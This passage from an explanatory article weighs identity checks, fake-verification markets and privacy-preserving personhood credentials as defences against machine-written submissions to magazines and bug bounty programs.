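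The court struck the law down unanimously on 23 August 2012. It said that the authorities could usually trace offenders through internet addresses, that offenders could get around the check by using another person's name and number, and that Korean users were moving to foreign sites and social networks, where the rule didn't apply. It also objected that the rule silenced people without a registration number, such as foreigners. In 2021 the court rejected a similar rule for news sites during election campaigns, in its *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*. It has since accepted identity checks on the message boards of public institutions, by five votes to four, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

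### Chinese domain names

Domain name registration is a closer comparison to automated submissions, because spammers register names in bulk and abandon them once they are blocklisted. In 2007 and 2008 almost anyone could get a name ending in .cn for one yuan, about 15 US cents, with very little paperwork. From 14 December 2009 the China Internet Network Information Center, which runs .cn, required written applications with supporting documents and stopped accepting individuals, according to the law firm Orrick's *China Strengthening Domain Name Registration* (2010). Krebs on Security (2010) reported that businesses had to submit a license and an identity card.

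In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, Liu, Levchenko and colleagues tracked the domains that appeared in three collections of spam and on a blocklist from November 2009 to March 2010, and checked when spammers had registered a sample of 1,000 of them. New .cn registrations almost vanished within days. Spammers kept using .cn names for about six weeks, probably from a stockpile, then switched to Russia's .ru names in a single week of late January, by which time their .ru registrations had reached the level of their old .cn ones. The total amount of spam didn't change.

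The paperwork may not fully explain even the fall in .cn registrations. The lowest price rose to 69 yuan, about $10, at the same time, and much of the fall came shortly before the center announced its policy. Liu and colleagues wonder whether some spammers had inside knowledge. Russia planned a similar rule from April 2010, but eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* reports that in August a third of the domains the company M86 Security saw in spam were still Russian.

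More recent evidence comes from Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*. They examined 14,474 domain names that criminals had registered for phishing, the theft of passwords and other details through fake websites. For each combination of seller and domain ending, they related the number of such names to 73 features, among them price, identity checks and the seller's response to abuse. Their estimates were:

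| Feature | Malicious registrations |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on who may register | 63% fewer |
| Each dollar off the price | 49% more |
| Software access for opening accounts or registering names | 401% more |

Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the restrictions reduce malicious registrations about as much as a $2.50 price rise. If a $1 price cut multiplies malicious registrations by 1.49, a $1 rise should divide them by 1.49, and a $2.50 rise by about 2.7, which leaves 37%. The restrictions include limits to one region or profession as well as identity checks, so the effect of identity checks alone could be larger or smaller.

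The 63% also reflects where criminals prefer to register, and some of it is probably displacement, as happened after the Chinese rule. Nosyk and colleagues expect that if every registry checked identities, criminals would use stolen ones or break into legitimate websites.

Pushing submitters to other platforms is enough for a platform that only wants to shrink its own queue, but it may leave reviewers elsewhere with more work. Bugcrowd and HackerOne introduced their identity checks within months of each other, which left banned researchers with fewer places to go. Someone banned from both can still send reports to the many projects that accept them by email.

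### What a second identity costs

For a phone check, in which a platform texts a code to the new user, researchers at the University of Cambridge track the price of a fake pass daily. Their Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index covers more than 500 platforms and nearly every country. It takes prices from large vendors and averages them, giving more weight to those with more verifications in stock, as COTSI's *Methodology* explains. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

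| Country of the phone number | Price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, their purchases worked 21% of the time with one big provider and over 90% of the time with another. At the lower rate, the average American price of 26 cents would come to about $1.24 per working account.

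The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that buyers must show photo identification. This is some evidence that identity rules make fake accounts more expensive. But such rules help an open platform very little, because a sender can usually register in a country where accounts are cheap and submit from anywhere. A magazine open to writers everywhere would get roughly the protection that prices in the cheapest country provide.

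Fooling a document check costs much more. The research company AMLTRIX studied 25 underground markets and found packs of document scans with matching selfies from $30 and verified crypto accounts for $200 to $400, according to SC Media. Protos' *Verified Kraken and Binance accounts going cheap on the dark web* listed earlier prices from $20 for a basic account at the crypto marketplace Paxful to $2,650 for an account at the German bank N26.

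These are asking prices, and the markets are hard to survey. When the security company CertiK studied this trade for *KYC'd Wallet Sales on Dark Net Markets*, it started with more than 300 market addresses, but only 182 had the right number of characters. The prices are also for accounts at banks and crypto exchanges. A verified bug bounty account could be cheaper, because fewer people want one, or more expensive, because fewer people sell them.

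As with paid captcha solutions, whether a second identity is worth buying depends on the chance *p* that a submission earns *V* dollars. But the sender can spread the price of an identity over every submission made before a ban, so an identity that costs *A* dollars and lasts for *k* submissions pays for itself when *pV* is greater than *A*/*k*.

In July 2026 GitHub set its public bounties at $250 for a low-severity flaw, $2,000 for a medium one, $5,000 for a high one and $10,000 for a critical one. Suppose that someone who buys identities could send GitHub ten reports with each one before being banned, and that Clarkesworld required an identity check and banned senders after one machine-written story. The table gives the success rate at which a new identity would pay for itself.

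| Price of a new identity | Low-severity flaw, $250 | Medium flaw, $2,000 | 5,000-word story, $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 (phone check, US) | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.04% |
| $30 (scans and selfies) | 1.2% | 0.15% | 5% |
| $300 (ready-verified account) | 12% | 1.5% | 50% |

If an identity cost $30, the check would deter nearly everyone who sends machine-written stories to Clarkesworld in the hope of a sale, because its editor bans people so quickly. It would deter fewer people from sending reports to a bug bounty. If just under 5% of a person's reports were valid, as at curl in 2025, and they found only low-severity flaws, they would lose money on $300 identities but profit from $30 ones. With medium-severity flaws they would profit from either, and would break even if only 1.5% of their reports were valid, which is about 66 worthless reports for each good one.

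Identity checks do little to deter a first attempt, because everyone already has one identity and can use it in a few minutes. The table applies to people who come back after a ban.

A buyer of a stolen identity would also have trouble collecting the money at HackerOne, because the name on the document has to match the name on the tax form. It is easier to pay a friend or relative to open an account, complete the identity check and receive the bounties while the banned researcher writes the reports. HackerOne's rules forbid having somebody else take the check, but Veriff would be checking a genuine passport against its owner's face.

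## Who cannot pass an identity check?

Neil Clarke considered and rejected identity checks when machine-written stories overwhelmed Clarkesworld in February 2023. He wrote in posts at the time that outside identity services were expensive and didn't work everywhere, so adopting one would be "the same as banning entire countries" (Korolov, 2023). He also decided against limiting submissions to authors who had submitted before, because that would shut out new writers.

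If 10,000 different people sent the 14,805 stories that Clarkesworld received in 2025, and an identity company charged a hypothetical $1.50 per check, the magazine would spend $15,000 a year on checks. The same money would buy 25 stories of 5,000 words.

The objection about countries has grown stronger since 2023, when Clarke feared that editors would start banning whole regions, as payment companies do. He kept his own regional data private because it could make honest authors look suspect. The first waves of machine-written stories came mostly from outside the United States. But in January 2026 Clarke reported that the United States, where most people could pass an identity check, had become the main source. He also said the stories he suspected of AI help were more likely to come from there and from a couple of the magazine's other regular top ten countries.

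The top ten countries, which include India, Nigeria and Brazil, sent 86.3% of the magazine's stories in 2025. The other 123 countries sent about 2,000, an average of 16 or 17 each. If an identity check cut off half of those 123 countries, the magazine's totals would hardly change, and its editor might not notice the loss.

### People without any official identification

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. More than half of them are children whose births nobody registered, so at most about 400 million are adults. The total was just over a billion in 2017 and 850 million in 2021.

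Over 85% of people without identification live in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and 412 million of them live in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026). About 80% of adults in that region have an ID, up from 72% in 2017, but the share is still below 70% in nine of its countries. Across all low- and middle-income countries, 95% of adults have one, according to Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says*.

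Men are significantly more likely than women to hold an ID in 12 developing economies, and in Niger the gap is about 20 percentage points. In the countries with the widest gaps, 47% of women without an ID said they would have to travel too far to apply, 42% lacked the documents they needed, and 35% found the fees too high. Some need an ID to get the documents required to apply for one. In Guinea and Togo, about two-thirds of women without an ID lacked the necessary documents.

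Few people without an ID would otherwise be sending stories or bug reports. In low-income countries, the World Bank's 2021 survey found that adults are less likely to have an ID if they are poor, live in the countryside or left school after the primary years. Many people without an ID are also offline. In 2024, 41% of adults without one said they couldn't buy a SIM card, and 155 countries require identification to buy one. Someone who has written a 5,000-word story in English and found a magazine to send it to probably has some kind of official document. However, the 2021 survey also found that adults under 25 were less likely to have one, and young people make up a large share of the newcomers that open platforms hope to reach.

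### The wrong kind of document

For people who do have an ID, the problem is often that the platform doesn't accept it. Amazon checks the identity of authors on Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, and publishes what it takes from each country in *Accepted IDs for Identity Verification*. As of August 2025, the list included:

| Country | Documents Amazon accepts |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Passport, driver's license, national ID |
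| India | Passport, driver's license, national ID, tax card, voter ID |
| Nigeria | Passport, driver's license, national ID, voter ID |
| Kenya | Passport, national ID |
| Senegal | Passport |
| Kosovo | None |

Amazon accepts a driver's license from every European country it supports except San Marino, but it accepts only a passport from 41 of the 54 African countries. Passports are expensive for people on low incomes, and most people who never travel abroad have no reason to get one, so a check that nominally covers Senegal excludes a large share of its adults.

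This is partly Amazon's choice. The identity company Yoti lists four kinds of document for Senegal in *Supported Documents* and also supports documents from Kosovo, where Amazon doesn't let anyone open a new account. A platform can therefore reduce the harm by choosing a service with wide coverage and turning that coverage on.

Yoti accepts some documents in non-Latin scripts only if the client asks for them, including national ID cards from Egypt, Japan, Russia and Taiwan, and driver's licenses from China and South Korea. Even then, only software reads them, and Yoti's staff can't type in the details if the software fails. Veriff runs HackerOne's checks. In late 2024, its *List of supported documents & languages* advertised coverage of more than 230 countries and territories but support for only the Latin, Cyrillic and Arabic scripts, though Veriff may have added others since. People from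 Japan or Thailand can usually use a passport instead, because passports repeat the holder's details in Latin letters.

People with paper identity documents can also fail these checks. The World Bank counted at least 14 countries that issue identity credentials on paper. Amazon can't process any paper ID, and Bugcrowd tells researchers that a license or ID should be a plastic card.

Sanctions exclude some people who have valid identity documents. Under its *Rules of Engagement*, GitHub can't reward anyone who is on a US sanctions list or lives in a country or region under US sanctions. Bugcrowd told The Stack that it could do no business in Crimea or in the parts of eastern Ukraine that Russia had declared separate republics. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, HackerOne withheld payments to researchers in Russia and Belarus but kept accepting their reports.

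GitHub's country rule depends on where someone lives, so an Iranian researcher in Berlin may be entitled to a bounty. But a passport shows nationality, and the researcher may still need a document that the identity service will accept.

### HackerOne's conditions

Researchers have to be at least 18 to pass HackerOne's identity check. Teenagers under 18 also find real security flaws, and HackerOne invites them to ask its support staff about alternatives, but it doesn't publish what the alternatives are.

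HackerOne automatically blocks VPNs, proxies and Apple's Private Relay during the check. It also prohibits private browsing windows, script-blocking extensions, and phones with the manufacturer's restrictions removed. Security researchers are more likely than most people to use all of these, and some need an unrestricted phone to test apps. Most can borrow an ordinary phone for five minutes. The VPN ban is a bigger obstacle for people in countries that censor the internet, who may need a VPN to reach the site or use one to hide their browsing from the authorities.

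The document must be physical, undamaged and unexpired. This excludes people who have only a photocopy or a digital ID on their phone, and anyone whose passport is at a consulate for a visa application. Researchers have to renew their yearly approval at least a month before the document expires, so someone waiting for a replacement passport can lose access even after years of good reports.

Other conditions affect smaller groups. The document must match the tax form, which is awkward for people who have recently changed their name, for example by marrying. HackerOne tells people to take off glasses and headgear for the photographs and mentions no exception for religious dress.

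HackerOne makes no exceptions for IDs that Veriff doesn't support and doesn't process them by hand, so people with those IDs have to wait until Veriff supports them. Veriff suggests that people who have trouble with the check ask the service provider, in this case HackerOne, about alternatives.

### Genuine people whom the software rejects

Some people who meet every requirement of an identity check are still rejected. The US General Services Administration tested five commercial identity products on nearly 4,000 volunteers, who each provided a photograph of their ID and a selfie. According to Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024), two products treated all groups alike, a third wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others, and a fourth worked better for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders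 than for everybody else. ID Tech Wire adds that the darker skin tones were 7 to 10 on the ten-step Monk scale.

Biometric Update reported that the fifth product wrongly rejected 53.1% of participants, with a margin of error of 8.2 points. One of the products that treated groups alike still rejected about 10.5%.

Retries reduce these failure rates, but probably by less than they would if each attempt failed independently. In that case, two attempts would cut a 10.5% failure rate to about 1% and a 53.1% rate to 28%, and the five attempts Bugcrowd allows would cut the higher rate to 4%. But the same person often fails repeatedly for the same reason. Bugcrowd warns that glasses, facial hair or an old photograph can make the face check fail, and these don't change between attempts.

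A platform can keep false rejections low if it tolerates more fakes. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security tested seven document-checking products on documents from Maryland and California, along with fakes. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one product met the goal for stopping fakes, and a different one met the goal for accepting genuine documents. Incode's product rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of the fakes, about one in seven (Biometric Update).

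In the same series of tests, ten of 16 products that match a selfie to a document met all the minimum requirements. According to Biometric Update, most extracted the photograph from the ID well for everyone, but a couple had more trouble doing so for some demographic groups than for others. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (Kabbani and colleagues, 2025) tested the measures in an international standard for judging whether an uploaded photograph is good enough. Most showed no clear bias, but two gave considerably different results for different skin tones.

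Neither American test shows how often the same products reject a Nigerian voter card or a worn Kenyan ID. Some indirect evidence comes from Smile ID, an identity company that works mainly in Africa. TechArena (2026) reported that 24% of the checks the company rejected in East Africa in 2025 were linked to suspected fraud. The other 76% were rejected for other reasons, and some presumably came from genuine applicants with a blurred photograph or a document the software couldn't read.

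Platforms can also shut people out by mistake when they enforce one account per person by comparing each newcomer's face with those of all verified users. An honest newcomer who wrongly matches someone might be treated as a banned user coming back. If two different people's faces match with probability *f* and the platform has *N* verified users, a newcomer wrongly matches at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With 100,000 users and a false match rate of one in a million, that is about 9.5%.

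Such mistakes would affect some groups more than others if the pictures were poor. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tested eight face recognition programs and found more false matches for South and Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces in CCTV images, but negligible differences in passport photographs. Webcam selfies are probably between the two in quality. A platform that compares only names and document numbers avoids this problem but is easier to fool.

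### People who cannot safely show a document

A writer may use a pen name because her family, employer or government would punish her for what she writes. An engineer may know about a flaw in his company's product and fear losing his job if he reports it. Both may have the valid passport and good camera they need to pass the check, but passing it creates a record that connects their name to the account.

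HackerOne doesn't share this identity record with the companies that receive the reports, and it gives verified researchers a forwarding address that hides their real email. This protects an engineer whose employer reads a report and wonders who sent it, but a court order to HackerOne or Veriff, or a breach at either company, could still reveal his identity.

Clarke expected editors to start asking for more contact details than some privacy-minded authors wanted to give. People who would rather not submit than show an ID leave no record, so nobody can count them. They may include some of the people whose work a platform most wants. Someone reporting wrongdoing, for example, usually knows something that few other people do. A platform that wants such reports needs a way to accept them anonymously, even if it checks everybody else's identity.

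Identity documents collected for these checks can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had breached an outside company that handled its customer support, and may have seen photographs of government IDs that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. As in the South Korean breach of 2011, people lost control of details they had handed over only because a website required them. Unlike a password, which can be changed quickly, a stolen picture of a passport stays useful to criminals until the passport expires, and often longer.

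A platform can reduce this risk by deleting the pictures after the check and keeping only the result. But then it has less to compare newcomers with, and less evidence if someone disputes a decision. Storing a hash of the document number would let the platform recognize the same passport if it were used again, but not the same person with a different document.

### Scientists without a university address

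Academic publishers have tried to design a check that doesn't depend on passports. In 2025 STM, an international association of scientific publishers, proposed a Researcher Identity Verification Framework in response to invented peer reviewers and companies that sell authorship of fake papers. The framework lets each journal decide how much evidence to ask for based on the risk.

Most of the preferred evidence of a researcher's identity comes from institutions. A researcher can log in through a university, confirm a university email address, or use a record that an employer or funder has vouched for in ORCID, a public registry of researchers. Someone without any of these can show an official document instead, or the journal can check by hand, for example by contacting the researcher's colleagues.

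Identity checks are harder to pass without an institutional email address. A physicist at a large European university can pass with one click, but a retired scientist, an independent scholar, or a doctor at a rural hospital that doesn't give its staff email addresses has to photograph a passport or wait for an editor to contact someone who knows them. Researchers in poorer countries are more likely to face these harder checks, since many use Gmail or a similar service for work. Publishers may also start to treat a personal email address as a warning sign, although it mostly reflects an employer's small computing budget.

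Institutional email addresses are not strong evidence either. Criminals can buy or hijack a university account, and a real academic can use their own to sell a place on a fake paper. Asking an author's colleagues requires no document and works in countries that no identity company covers, but it favors people whose colleagues the journal already knows. Clarke saw a larger version of this problem in accepting only authors who had submitted before.

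### What exceptions cost

Supporters of identity checks can answer most of these objections by pointing to alternatives for people who cannot pass one. HackerOne's unpaid programs accept reports without a check, and journals can verify people by hand. If exceptions like these worked well, a check could keep banned senders out and still admit almost everyone else.

Exceptions take work, often from the people the check was supposed to relieve. If 5% of a magazine's 10,000 authors couldn't pass and asked for an exception, and each request took 20 minutes, the requests would take 167 hours a year, or about four working weeks. The staff would also be judging documents that a specialized company couldn't read, and would have little chance of spotting a good fake.

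Exceptions also attract the people the check is meant to stop. If a magazine waived the check for anyone in a country its identity service didn't cover, a banned sender could claim to live there and use a VPN to support the claim. Broader waivers make the ban easier to evade. Exceptions that require evidence also create a second store of personal documents, often in support staff's mailboxes rather than in a system designed for the purpose. The leaked IDs of Discord users came from an appeals process of this kind.

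A cheaper exception is to let unverified people in but give them less. HackerOne's unpaid programs, for example, accept unverified people but don't pay them. This costs HackerOne little, but it most hurts the people who most need the money, many of whom live in the countries with the weakest document coverage.

A magazine could instead read verified authors first and put everyone else in a separate queue, like the one Clarke keeps for suspicious stories. He says reading that queue has added substantially to his work, which he accepts in order to keep submissions open. An identity check would help him only if it removed more stories from that queue than it added, and in the first year most of the unverified authors would probably be honest.

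## Can people prove they are human without showing who they are?

A magazine that wants its bans to last only needs to recognize writers it has already banned, even if it doesn't know their names. A passport check reveals far more than the magazine needs, and somebody then has to keep that information safe.

Since the 1980s cryptographers have worked on credentials that prove one fact about their holder and nothing else. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues applied the idea to an internet where programs can pass for people. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, without revealing who. An issuer, such as a government, a nonprofit or a company, checks that someone is a person it hasn't enrolled before, so each person gets only one credential from it. The holder can then prove to any website that they have a credential, and neither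 the website nor the issuer can tell whose it is.

The scheme works only if software can't pass as a person offline, so enrollment has to include something done in person, such as an earlier visit to a passport office. It also works only if software can't break the cryptography.

### From enrollment to a submission

Adler and colleagues sketch several designs. In one, a writer enrolls by showing the issuer evidence such as a passport, and the issuer checks that nobody has already enrolled with it. The writer's phone then generates two linked numbers. It keeps one, the private key, and sends the other, the public key, to the issuer, which adds it to a list of valid keys. The issuer can record that the passport has been used without recording which key went with it. It also has to avoid recording the time, which could later link the passport to the key.

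When the writer sends a story, the phone proves to the magazine that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list, without revealing which one. This is a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true while telling them nothing else.

A woman can convince a color-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colors without telling him which is red. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and she says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. Phones do something comparable with arithmetic. According to *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), an existing method can prove possession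 of a government-signed digital document in under a second.

So far the magazine knows only that a credential holder sent the story. To count submissions, it also needs to know whether the same holder has sent others. The phone therefore computes a pseudonym from its private key *s* and the name of the site:

pseudonym = *H*(*s*, site)

Nobody can run the function *H* backwards, so the magazine can't work out the key *s* from the pseudonym. The same key and site always give the same pseudonym, so the magazine recognizes a returning writer. A different site gets an unrelated pseudonym, so two magazines that compare their records can't match the writer's pseudonyms. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that the pseudonym was calculated correctly, so the writer can't invent a new one.

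A platform could also include the month in the formula. It then couldn't link a person's June submission to their July one, but its bans would expire at the end of each month. Clarkesworld would probably want permanent pseudonyms, since its authors expect the editor to remember them. A platform that takes reports of wrongdoing might prefer monthly ones.

Lost phones are a problem for any issuer that keeps few records. If it doesn't know which key belonged to the person reporting the loss, it can't cancel that key before issuing a replacement, so anyone could falsely claim a loss and end up with two credentials. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials expire quickly. With monthly expiry, a false claim would give the cheat a second credential for a month at most.

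### One person with a thousand accounts, and a thousand renters

Suppose a platform accepts two submissions a month from each credential. A person's pseudonym depends on their key and the site, so all their accounts on the site share one pseudonym, and the platform accepts only two submissions a month from someone with a thousand accounts. If the limit applied to each account instead, that person could send 2,000. The curl project spends 1.5 to 12 hours of labor on each security report. At that rate, one person could use up at most 24 hours a month under the credential limit, compared with at least 3,000 under the account limit.

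The limit is looser if the platform accepts several issuers, because each issuer checks only its own records. With three issuers that each allow two submissions a month, one person could send six.

Suppose a thousand people each rent their credential to the same sender. The platform receives 2,000 submissions from a thousand pseudonyms, each within its limit, and accepts them all. The cryptography cannot distinguish these from honest submissions.

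The sender does have to pay the renters. As with a bought identity, renting is profitable when a submission's expected earnings exceed its cost, which is half the monthly rent here. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud and getting around login checks, at a median price of $25. If the monthly rent were also $25, the 2,000 submissions would cost $25,000, or $12.50 each. Someone hoping to sell a $600 story would then need a better than 1 in 48 chance of success. In 2025 only about one in 83 of Clarkesworld's submissions even reached a second reading. At $1 a month, the sender would break even with a 1 in 1,200 chance.

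Rents may well end up closer to $1, because most people lose very little by renting out a pseudonym. Someone who never planned to write for Clarkesworld loses nothing if the magazine bans his pseudonym, and the ban can't affect him on other sites because his pseudonyms there are unrelated. Keeping pseudonyms unrelated protects honest writers' privacy, but it also lowers rents.

Bans still make renting harder to sustain, because a banned sender has to find another person rather than open another account. If the magazine caught every sender at the first machine-written story, a thousand renters would provide a thousand submissions in total, instead of 2,000 every month.

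Account renting has already overwhelmed one small system, Idena, a blockchain network that tried to make sure each member was a separate person by having everyone take a test at the same time. Porcelli cites research by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, who found that the network had split into hidden pools. Most of the pools' operators at best paid members to hand over their keys, and in May 2022, 23 operators held roughly two-fifths or more of all accounts. However, Idena had only several thousand members, and it gave them cryptocurrency, which was an unusually direct reason to collect accounts.

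Some people may not have had a choice about proving they are human. An employer or a relative can take somebody's phone, and a proof made under pressure looks the same as any other.

Adler and colleagues want issuers to make holders reconfirm their identity periodically, or to let credentials expire. This helps people whose credentials were stolen, but a holder who willingly rents out a credential can renew it. Porcelli describes two stronger deterrents that nobody has yet built into the relevant standards. One reveals a token owner's identity if the token is used too often in one place, which wouldn't catch a rented token used for no more than two submissions a month. The other makes selling a token risky by letting the buyer steal the seller's secret. It might work if the same secret protected something the seller valued, such as a bank account. Without such a measure, *Scarcity Is Not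 Enough* (2026) points out, limits per person work only to the extent that people can't resell or share their credentials.

### Government documents and the European wallet

An issuer can limit each person to one credential by relying on a document that people can't easily get twice. Many passports carry a chip with signed data that a phone can read, and this data is much harder to fake than the photographs that Veriff and similar companies examine. A private issuer can use these documents without the government's involvement.

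The largest project that could supply such credentials is the European Union's digital identity wallet, a free app that every member state must offer its residents. It holds an identity record signed by the state. Showing this record directly to a magazine would compromise the holder's privacy, because any two sites that received it could tell they had the same visitor. EU rules also require sites to register before asking a wallet for data.

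Porcelli's solution puts one registered intermediary between the wallets and the sites. Once per period, a person's wallet shows the intermediary a valid identity record without disclosing the name. The intermediary signs a fixed number of tokens, and the person's browser uses one at each visit to a site that requests one. The site checks the signature and lets the visitor in.

The go-between signs the tokens without seeing them, using a blind signature. In simplified form, the browser picks a random token *m* and a random number *r* to disguise it. It sends the go-between *m* · *r*<sup>*e*</sup>, where *e* is part of the go-between's public key. The go-between signs by raising this to its secret power *d*, which gives *m*<sup>*d*</sup> · *r*, because the keys are chosen so that *d* undoes *e*. (All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large number.) The browser divides by *r*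 to get *m*<sup>*d*</sup>, a valid signature on the token. If a site later hands the token back, the go-between can't tell whose it was.

This works better for reading than for submitting. A token contains no pseudonym, so a magazine couldn't ban the person who used it. The go-between could refuse that person more tokens, but it never sees what they submit. Porcelli acknowledges that comments, edits and votes need a pseudonym for each site. Current wallet designs also let people delete a pseudonym and create another, so one person could return to the go-between for extra tokens. A wallet that limits each person to one pseudonym would fix this. The designers consider such a wallet necessary in the long run but haven't yet specified how to build it.

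The wallets are late. Member states had until 24 December 2026 to provide them, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had done so. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) cited Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official, as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. Digital rights groups warn that the privacy safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

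Even a finished wallet would cover only people living in the EU. Clarkesworld gets most of its stories from the United States, so it would need other issuers for most of its authors.

### World ID and iris scans

An issuer can instead use irises or fingerprints, which nearly everyone has, including people without a passport. It can check each newcomer against everybody it has already enrolled.

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the largest system of this kind and was co-founded by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Torpey (2026) explains in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that a spherical device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises, and World issues a World ID if the person has not registered before. World says it has verified about 18 million people, up from the 6 million sign-ups it announced in July 2024. That is about one person in 450 worldwide.

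In October 2026 World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries. But users still have to visit an Orb to prove that they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, so a writer can download the app in a country where she can't get the credential. Governments also affect where people can enroll. By August 2024 several had investigated World or restricted its data collection over alleged breaches of local law, and some had since lifted their restrictions.

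A breach of iris data would be as hard to repair as a breach of face photographs. Outsiders also find it hard to confirm that a scanner has no hidden way to copy or alter data. World has published the Orb's designs for others to inspect, but that doesn't prove that a particular Orb was built to match them.

World also has a cryptocurrency, WLD, so some of its reasons for enrolling people have little to do with filtering submissions. In October it began offering World ID to Zoom's business customers so that people on a call can show they aren't deepfakes. Torpey notes that two of its first partners, Pantera Capital and Bain Capital, had bought WLD, Bain through its cryptocurrency arm. Their participation is therefore weak evidence that organizations with no stake in World want the credential, and a Zoom call among colleagues is very different from a stranger's submission to a magazine.

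Adler and colleagues have their own connection to World. Two of the lead authors worked at OpenAI, and an employee of Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, contributed to the ideas. The paper discloses this and states that it doesn't endorse World ID.

### Vouching among people who know each other

A third kind of issuer relies on personal acquaintance. It starts with some people it already trusts and gives newcomers a credential when enough members vouch for them. Newcomers don't need an identity document or an eye scan.

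Vouching is good evidence that a person exists, but weaker evidence that they have only one credential. A person's colleagues and chess club could each vouch for them under a different name. Invented people are a bigger risk, because they can vouch for one another. If one vouch is enough and each member can vouch for three others, a dishonest member could create three false identities, each of which could create three more, for a total of 1,092 after six rounds.

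Issuers can require several vouches from people who aren't connected to each other, or look for suspicious patterns in who vouches for whom. Stricter checks exclude more newcomers who know few members, such as a first-time author in a country where nobody has joined yet. Issuers can also combine vouching with a simple biometric check, though this may put off people who chose vouching to avoid biometrics.

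### Issuers' power and the pressure to enroll

An issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, whatever evidence it relies on. If it secretly made 10,000, whoever held them could send 20,000 submissions a month to the platform in the example. The platform couldn't identify the false credentials, because it can't see who is behind any pseudonym. Outside audits would make this riskier for the issuer. A platform could also stop accepting an issuer it distrusted, but that would lock out the issuer's honest users.

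Issuers can also refuse people. A government that wants to silence a critic could deny her a credential or cancel the document it is based on. Adler and colleagues therefore want several issuers, so that someone the state rejects can turn to a nonprofit or a company. But each additional issuer raises the number of submissions a person can make. If the platform in the example accepted ten issuers, its limit of two a month would become 20 for anyone who enrolled with all of them.

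Having several issuers also helps with uneven coverage, since people without documents could enroll through a biometric or vouching system. But the gaps probably overlap. Someone without an ID in a remote village is also likely to live far from the nearest Orb and may not have a phone that can store a key.

Critics of the proposal also worry that people who don't enroll would come under suspicion. Adler and colleagues concede that readers may discount posts from people without a credential. Their argument about AI agents also applies to people: once most trustworthy users show a credential, others infer that anyone who doesn't has something to hide. An optional credential could become compulsory in practice. People may also fear that a credential will expose them even if the cryptography is sound, and websites can still track visitors through their internet address and browser.

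One argument for credentials that prove someone is human without identifying them is that the likely alternative is worse, because platforms with no private way to tell that a user is human will more often ask for passports. This is a good argument where a platform already checks identities, as HackerOne does, although HackerOne would still need a name to pay a bounty. It is weaker for a magazine that asks only for an email address, because a credential would be a new demand on its writers. Such a magazine could reduce the pressure to get one by using credentials only for something extra, such as a faster reading, and still accepting submissions without them.

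### Agents that act for a verified person

A personhood credential doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote a submission. Its holder can let a program use it, and Porcelli deliberately allows this within the holder's limit. The credential wouldn't help a magazine that refuses machine-written stories recognize them, but it would make the magazine's bans harder to evade.

Adler and colleagues propose that people vouch for their AI agents with their own credentials. The platform counts an agent's submissions toward the person's limit and, if the agent misbehaves, suspends the person's right to vouch for any agent. If the limit were two submissions a month, ten agents working for one person would share those two. A blind writer whose agent can't get past a strict captcha could still submit to a platform that accepted such delegated credentials.

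The limit has to apply to the person, because software has no natural limit. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that iris scans and social ties can't establish that an agent is unique, since its owner can copy it almost for free. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each person at most one root credential and linking every agent to its owner, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner. This would expose coordinated agents, but it would also somewhat reduce the privacy of people who use several agents for innocent reasons.

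*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a system without such a limit, the feedback about AI agents that use ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for agents. On the Base blockchain, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the feedback as coming from Sybil attacks. The rate was the same for feedback that claimed proof of payment as for feedback with no evidence. The study didn't test whether personhood credentials would fix the problem.

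Companies have started to offer such credentials for agents. In October 2026 World outlined possible checks for agents acting on a person's behalf and included agent verification in tools for banks (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). But banks already know their customers' names, so their experience will provide little evidence of how well the checks work with anonymous strangers.

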